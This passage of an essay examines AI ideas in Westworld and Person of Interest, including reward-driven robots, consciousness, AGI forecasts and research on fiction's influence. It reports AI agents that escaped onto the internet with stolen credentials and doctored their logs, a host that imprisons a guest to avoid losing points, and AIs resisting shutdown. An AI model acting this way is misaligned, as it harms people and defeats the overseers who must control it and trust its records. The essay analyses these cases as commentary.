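If technicians erase everything the robot has learned, Riedl said, it is as though nothing had happened. If they miss something, the robot may begin to avoid the actions or people that made it lose points. A robot that can plan may go further and look for the easiest way to prevent the loss, which Riedl said "can also mean acting in advance to stop humans from harming them".

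Suppose a host loses 100 points when a guest shoots it, 20 if it hides all day and neglects its storyline, and 5 if it locks the guest in a cellar before the shooting. A host that retains nothing from earlier days follows its routine and loses 100, but one that retains enough to predict the shooting locks the guest up because that loses the fewest points. It has no grudge against the guest, and his interests don't enter the calculation. The designers could add a penalty for harming guests, but they would have to define harm well enough to cover whatever the host might think of next, which is again the problem of value loading.

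*Westworld*'s reveries fit this argument well because they depend on this kind of incomplete erasure. A viewer could remove consciousness from the story and still plausibly explain why the park becomes dangerous.

Riedl's robot would behave differently from a host seeking revenge, though, because it acts only to avoid future losses. It would ignore a guest who had tortured it for years if he had lost interest in doing so, and it might attack a harmless newcomer who looked like him. A park manager who had learned from the series to watch for anger or signs of self-awareness could miss the problem.

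Simon Stringer, who directed an Oxford center for theoretical neuroscience and AI, took the opposite view in Nautilus' *Westworld Is Strikingly Real* (2016). He said that AI would threaten people only when it began to understand the world, and that only conscious systems would ever do so. He contrasted a program that only learns to match responses to patterns of pixels with a rat that has learned the layout of a maze and takes another path when its usual one is blocked. Riedl's planning robot needs something like the rat's knowledge of the maze, but Stringer gave no reason why a machine could not have that knowledge without being conscious.

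Events in 2026 also count against him. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, describes in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026) how roughly 1,200 AI agents, instructed only to maximize their score on a test, used a makeshift message board to coordinate a hacking attack. They escaped onto the internet with stolen credentials and edited their logs to hide this. Suleyman is certain that no AI is conscious, and anyone who agrees has to conclude that an AI can be dangerous without being conscious. The agents were supposedly sealed off from one another, so the case also gives reason to doubt Murphy's confidence in explicit limits.

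Riedl may be wrong about feeling. Novella, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, thinks the reward and aversion circuits of a nervous system have to feel like something. If the same is true of machines, the host in the example suffers when it loses its 100 points. Whether the host is conscious determines whether the guests have wronged it, but it locks up the same guest either way.

James O'Brien, a computer scientist at Berkeley, reached a similar conclusion in *The Westworld Blunder* (2025), an essay for Towards Data Science. He argued that the hosts' rage would end in the same killings whether they felt it or only acted it out. In his view, the blunder is building robots that suffer or appear to without letting them know that they are playing a part. He imagined a park where a guest could say a safe word and the robot bandit would calmly explain that its mind was on a server downstairs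 and that it didn't mind being shot. The robot would also know to drop the act in a real tornado. By Riedl's argument, the bandit's indifference to being shot matters more than its knowledge that the robbery is a game, because if it still lost points for damage, it would have the same reason to disarm the sheriff.

### The bicameral mind

Chalmers accepted that the hosts were conscious but not the show's explanation of how they became conscious. He thought the writers were trying to explain robots' awareness of themselves, and he told Conn that the bicameral mind was "hopeless as a theory" even of that. He thought it would be much easier to program a robot to monitor its own thoughts than to make it first mistake them for someone else's voice.

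The difference between feeling something and being aware of oneself matters to the plot. A creature can be in pain without recognizing the voice in its head as its own. If Chalmers is right that the hosts are sentient, Dolores was probably sentient long before she recognized the voice as hers, and the guests had been torturing someone all along. She must already have had a mind to make that discovery, though the finale treats it as the moment her mind began.

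Novella was kinder to the theory. He thinks of consciousness as the brain talking to itself in an endless circuit, so he found the inner voice "probably not a bad metaphor" for it. He and Chalmers disagree deeply about consciousness, but they disagree less about the show than it seems. A robot that monitors its own thoughts has the kind of loop Novella describes, and he was not defending Jaynes's account of early humans.

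Arnold first pictured consciousness as a pyramid, with memory, improvisation and self-interest as the steps toward it. Steve Ramirez, a neuroscientist at Boston University who appeared with Murphy on Science Friday, thought this a useful metaphor but too much like a ladder. He described the brain as "a soup of modules", with separate components for language, memory and understanding other people. Murphy said the best designs in AI and robotics had a similar mixture. She also loved Ford's speech about there being no threshold at which a being becomes fully alive, because it matched her own experience of intelligence as a spectrum. The series then contradicts Ford by giving Dolores such a threshold.

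These objections barely affect Riedl's argument, which depends only on leftover memories and an ability to plan. The show's theory of consciousness is poor, but the reveries are a rather good example of how a safety measure can fail.

### Personhood since 2018

Noessel's reason for setting personhood aside is much less convincing now. O'Brien does not think current AI is conscious, but he wrote in 2025 that he was less sure than before, because AI systems were acquiring memory and other capabilities that he had earlier listed as prerequisites. He thought it much worse to abuse a sentient being than to waste some courtesy on a machine. *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (Shanklin, 2026) reported that in October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, prohibited such treatment of its models. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel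 Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026) described a backlash, with a debate over whether software should be treated like a person. Suleyman had already argued in September that this kind of courtesy could do great harm, because training Claude to think that it may be conscious, and that people may owe it care, could make it impossible to control. EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026) reported that Microsoft would not adopt comparable measures. Suleyman was writing about Claude, but his reasoning also applies to the hosts, who could become dangerous by believing that people had wronged them, even if they had never felt anything.

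## The place of the series in public debate about AI

Semafor reports that Nolan held the premiere of *Westworld* in San Francisco and that Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, attended. Nolan also said he had spoken with people in the AI field who were "basing some of their ideas on the reveries". He couldn't decide whether to feel alarmed or flattered.

Semafor makes the stronger claim that some AI labs have based new techniques on the reveries, but its only evidence is Nolan's account, and he names no laboratory and describes no technique. The story is plausible. A chatbot that forgets every conversation is a little like a host after a wipe, and developers have been trying to give chatbots a lasting memory. One common method saves notes from earlier conversations and retrieves those that resemble what the user has just written. A reverie is similar, since a small cue brings back an old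 experience. But in 1982 the physicist John Hopfield had already described a network that recalled whole memories from partial cues, so researchers did not need *Westworld* for the idea and may only have found the reveries a good way to talk about it.

Nolan and Joy have mostly used *Westworld* to talk about other kinds of AI. In May 2018 an interviewer asked whether AI would develop as it does in the show, and Nolan replied, "No, not at all." In WBUR's *The Popularity Of 'Westworld' Points To Our Anxiety About AI*, he called the series a parable and said he was more worried about the algorithms behind people's Facebook feeds. He saw social media as a dress rehearsal for AI that society had failed. Joy added that an intelligence without a body could do more damage than a humanlike robot, because people give it their data without expecting consequences. By 2024, according to Semafor, Nolan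 mainly feared "humans misusing or being misled by these technologies".

### Did Person of Interest predict AI?

Semafor claims in a headline that *Person of Interest* "predicted AI", and its article gives several plot points as examples. The Machine understands speech and writing and predicts what people will do. Its followers get into a gunfight over game consoles because they need the graphics chips, and Samaritan arranges a huge theft of generators because it needs energy. Most of these plot points have some real-life counterpart, but most already had one when the writers were working on the show.

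| In the series | Already visible at the time | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| An AI understands speech and writing | IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011, and Apple launched the voice assistant Siri on its phones that October | Chatbots converse fluently |
| An AI predicts which individuals will kill or die | Some police departments were trying software that forecast where crimes were likely | Nobody can reliably do this |
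| People fight over game consoles for their graphics chips | The US Air Force built a supercomputer from about 1,700 PlayStation 3 consoles in 2010 | AI companies compete for graphics chips, and the US restricts their export |
| An AI steals generators | The National Security Agency was building a data center in Utah that needed 65 megawatts, roughly what 50,000 American homes use | AI companies compete for electricity, and Elon Musk's xAI brought in portable gas turbines to run a data center in Memphis |

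Speech was not a bold prediction in 2011. The chips and generators are more impressive because they show that the writers understood how much hardware and power an advanced AI would need. *Ex Machina*, released in the same period, fits its AI into a robot's head. In reality, companies are buying the chips and turbines, whereas Samaritan goes after generators on its own initiative. The AI agents that coordinated a hacking attack in 2026 resemble Samaritan more closely than anything on Semafor's list from the year before. The whole series depends on the one prediction that has not come true, that a computer could foresee a murder by looking at someone's life.

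"I wouldn't credit us with any particular gift for prophecy," Nolan told Semafor, adding that the pieces were there for anyone who cared to look. He describes his own sources in interviews. In World Screen's *Exclusive Interview*, he traces the surveillance theme to the security cameras he saw as a child in 1970s Britain and to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates could be watched at any time. While writing *The Dark Knight*, in which Batman tracks the Joker through the city's cellphones, he realized that only neural networks could process so much data. In Press and Appearances' *Executive Producers Jonah Nolan and Greg Plageman Talk Person of Interest* (2013), he cites the books of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who had long predicted human-level AI by 2029.

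Nolan also consulted Musk and two founders of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, and he credits them and his writers for the technical details. This helps explain the show's accuracy, since some of the people who told him what AI might become spent the next decade building it.

Nolan made one checkable prediction of his own, about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would emerge. He used the term to mean an AI about as intelligent as a person that companies could put to work on particular tasks. In 2014 he told BuzzFeed's Kate Aurthur he was "pretty confident" it would emerge within ten years. That same year he told Gizmodo it would take five to ten years and might happen during the run of Person of Interest. He said he would be delighted, "as long as it's not the one that enslaves us all immediately."

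AGI had not arrived when the show ended in 2016, or when the ten years in Nolan's 2014 forecast ran out in 2024. Semafor wrote in 2025 that the forecast "now seems about right". That is generous, since the AI models of 2024 could write and converse well but could not do most office jobs unsupervised. They have improved so much since then that Nolan may have been only a few years early, depending on how strictly AGI is defined. Experts at the time were more cautious, and so far his guess looks better than theirs. In *Superintelligence*, also published in 2014, Bostrom reported surveys in which the median expert gave human-level AI an even chance by 2040.

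Nolan was also partly right about who would build AI. He told Aurthur that private corporations were running the real race, whereas in his show the government commissions the Machine. Speaking to Gizmodo, he named two rich rivals, Larry Page of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook. Google became one of the leaders, but two others, OpenAI and Anthropic, did not yet exist.

### Press lists

Journalists now often include *Person of Interest* in lists of fiction about AI, and do so more readily than they did a few years ago. In *The best A.I. movies and TV shows*, Roberts (2020) used *Westworld*, among other titles, to illustrate Hollywood's main ideas about AI. He mentioned *Person of Interest* only when he asked his fellow technology reporters at *Fortune* for suggestions, and he introduced it as a "Westworld precursor". In April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, Gizmodo included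 it in *10 Fictional AI, Ranked by How Likely They Are to Kill Us* (2023). Tom's Guide's *5 shows about AI that will make you freak out a little* finds that the series has become "a bit unnerving" now that AI helps children with their homework and writes computer code.

*Westworld* still seems to be the more recognizable name. When students in Poland wrote a report on AI in popular culture for Wikimedia Europe, SWPS University titled its announcement *From The Matrix to Westworld*.

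These lists reflect what journalists remember and expect readers to enjoy. Gizmodo ranked its AIs by how dangerous they were, and Roberts asked around the office. Unlike Chris Noessel in his *Untold AI* ranking, none of these writers compared the stories with AI research. The format also encourages writers to present fiction as forecasting. The Guardian's *From Years and Years to Black Mirror* (2025) promised the best television "prophecies" of how AI will end us all, and asked whether AI would take every job, prevent every crime or finally become better than a trainee copywriter.

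### Fiction in AI safety teaching

People who teach AI safety also use fiction, but seldom these two series. AISafety.info, a website that explains the subject to newcomers, has an article on stories that illustrate *misalignment*, in which an AI's goals differ from those its makers intended. It begins with King Midas and the Sorcerer's Apprentice, who get exactly what they ask for and regret it. Its film examples are *2001*, *Ex Machina*, *The Terminator*, *Upgrade* and a recent *Mission: Impossible*. It also uses Isaac Asimov's story "Liar!", in which a robot ordered never to harm people discovers that it will hurt someone whether it tells the truth or keeps quiet. The article mentions neither *Person of Interest* nor *Westworld*.

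Samaritan, from *Person of Interest*, would have suited public debate about AI well, especially since many in the field are tired of *The Terminator*. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute recalls that every early article about the institute's work on AI risk "had a Terminator in it". Critics of the film complain that audiences take Skynet to be malicious, and that nobody would have much reason to build a killer robot in human form. AISafety.info also reports arguments in the film's defense: Skynet attacks people because they threaten its goals, it fights back when they try to switch it off, and competition makes its creation hard to avoid. Finch's failed prototypes in *Person of Interest* could illustrate the danger of switching an AI off, and they involve no androids. Teachers might also use Omohundro's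 observation that the later seasons are about intelligent systems developing agency and coming into conflict with one another.

The most likely reason for the omission is that an example saves time only if the audience already knows it. Most people know roughly what happens in *The Terminator*, but explaining Samaritan requires first explaining Finch, the Machine and several seasons of plot.

AISafety.info also warns readers against generalizing from fictional evidence, or treating events in a story as if they showed what would happen in reality. The phrase goes back to a 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the risks of AI. He noticed that discussions of AI's future tended to open with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, as though these were cases from history. A historical case at least shows that something can happen, while a film's events are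 chosen by a writer to make a good film.

Yudkowsky also argued that a story cannot express uncertainty. A forecaster can give one outcome a 30% chance and another 20%, but a novelist has to choose one. To show how odd the alternative would be, Yudkowsky wrote a scene whose hero carries a space sword with one probability and a crowbar with another. Each choice also makes the whole story less likely. If a plot needs five independent developments, each with a 70% chance, all five will happen only about 17% of the time. Yet a story with all five will probably feel more convincing than a bare statement of any one of them, because the details make it easy to picture.

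Finch's success with the Machine is a clear case of fictional evidence. It doesn't show whether a programmer could really teach an AI to value people, because the Machine learns to value them when the writers decide that it does. Likewise, the hosts' uprising in *Westworld* doesn't show that mistreated robots would rebel, because Nolan and Joy wrote it that way when they thought it would make a good finale.

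A story can illustrate a mechanism without proving anything, and AISafety.info recommends using stories this way, as "illustrations rather than arguments". A simple test is whether an argument remains without the story. When the Machine tricks people into shipping its servers to safety, the underlying argument is the case for instrumental convergence. Someone who has never seen the show can check that reasoning, and the scene only makes it easier to remember. The chess lesson in "If-Then-Else" describes the problem of value loading well, but it offers no argument that Finch's solution would work.

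Even a sound illustration can mislead people about how likely something is. AISafety.info points out that some dangerous kinds of misalignment would make dull television, so screenwriters tend to leave them out. A specialist interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* extended this criticism to the books of Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark. The interviewee said that their "wonderful stories" make the risks of general AI easy to discuss, but that the greatest risk may lie elsewhere. Bostrom's example of an AI that paralyzes people's faces into a grin is itself a very short piece of science fiction. Readers may well remember only the grin, although the reasoning about badly worded instructions doesn't depend on it.

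### Effects on public opinion

How much this matters outside the field depends on how much fiction influences what people think about AI. Researchers have studied that influence for films and science fiction generally, but none of the studies below covered *Person of Interest* or *Westworld*.

In the most recent study, *Envisioning AI futures* (2026), Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, none of whom studied science or technology. They interviewed half in 2021–22, before ChatGPT, and half in 2024–25. They asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI, however unlikely, and separately asked what the student actually expected.

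Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without prompting. Of the eight who said it had not influenced them, seven had mentioned it anyway. About a third of the students used a title in place of a description, and one answered the question about a bad future with just "Like the Matrix!" Another said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." The students had much more trouble describing good futures. They tended to describe smart homes and robots that do the dishes, which is not very different from the present.

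Most of the students did not expect the films to come true. Only two found science fiction highly realistic and six dismissed it completely. The rest thought it exaggerated real problems, and they generally put the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. Vicsek and Pinter conclude that fiction limits what people can imagine more than it determines what they expect. This partly supports Yudkowsky, who worried that people start from a film even when they don't believe it. One student said *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner* came to mind first, but on reflection such a future seemed unlikely. Vicsek and Pinter also raise the opposite danger, that people may dismiss a real concern because it sounds like a film.

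The sample was small and unrepresentative, and interviews cannot show what the students would have thought if they had never encountered science fiction. The students interviewed after ChatGPT's release relied less on films and more on their own experience with AI. A lot changed in those three years besides the students' access to chatbots, but it makes sense that people rely less on films like *The Terminator* to understand AI once they have used it themselves.

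Surveys cover more people, but their results make it hard to separate cause from effect. Using national survey data, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) found in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* that watching science fiction predicted people's attitudes to AI. But people who already have strong feelings about technology may choose to watch more science fiction. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a poll in which 58% of respondents said they got information about AI from movies, television and social media. The poll grouped all three together, so the figure is weak evidence about television. The same paper cites a British survey of responses to eight common stories about AI, most of which caused more concern than excitement.

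Researchers can isolate the effect of a film by choosing at random who watches it. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed 29 students *Robot and Frank*, a 2012 film about an aging jewel thief and the robot that looks after him. Another 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a science fiction film from the same year with no robots in it. Afterwards, both groups rated on five-point scales how clear an idea they had of robots that care for the elderly and how willing they would be to use one.

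The robot film raised the clarity rating by a full point, and almost all of that gain remained two weeks later. Willingness to use a robot rose by only 0.16 points, and with so few students, the true effect could have been anything from a drop of about a third of a point to a rise of about two-thirds. The researchers found an indirect path in which the film gave students a clearer idea of robots, those with a clearer idea felt that robots suited them better, and those students were more willing to use one. However, only the first step came from the random assignment. The later steps are correlations, and students who already liked robots may have given higher ratings throughout. The researchers also suggested that a clearer idea of a technology might put some people off.

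*The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a review of English-language research published up to 2025, likewise found no simple effect on the public and concluded that the influence depends heavily on context. Extending any of these results to Nolan's series is therefore risky. *Robot and Frank* is a gentle 89-minute film about a helpful robot. A viewer who watched all of *Person of Interest* spent more than 70 hours with one AI that protects people and another that rules them, and might have come away with either more or less trust in AI.
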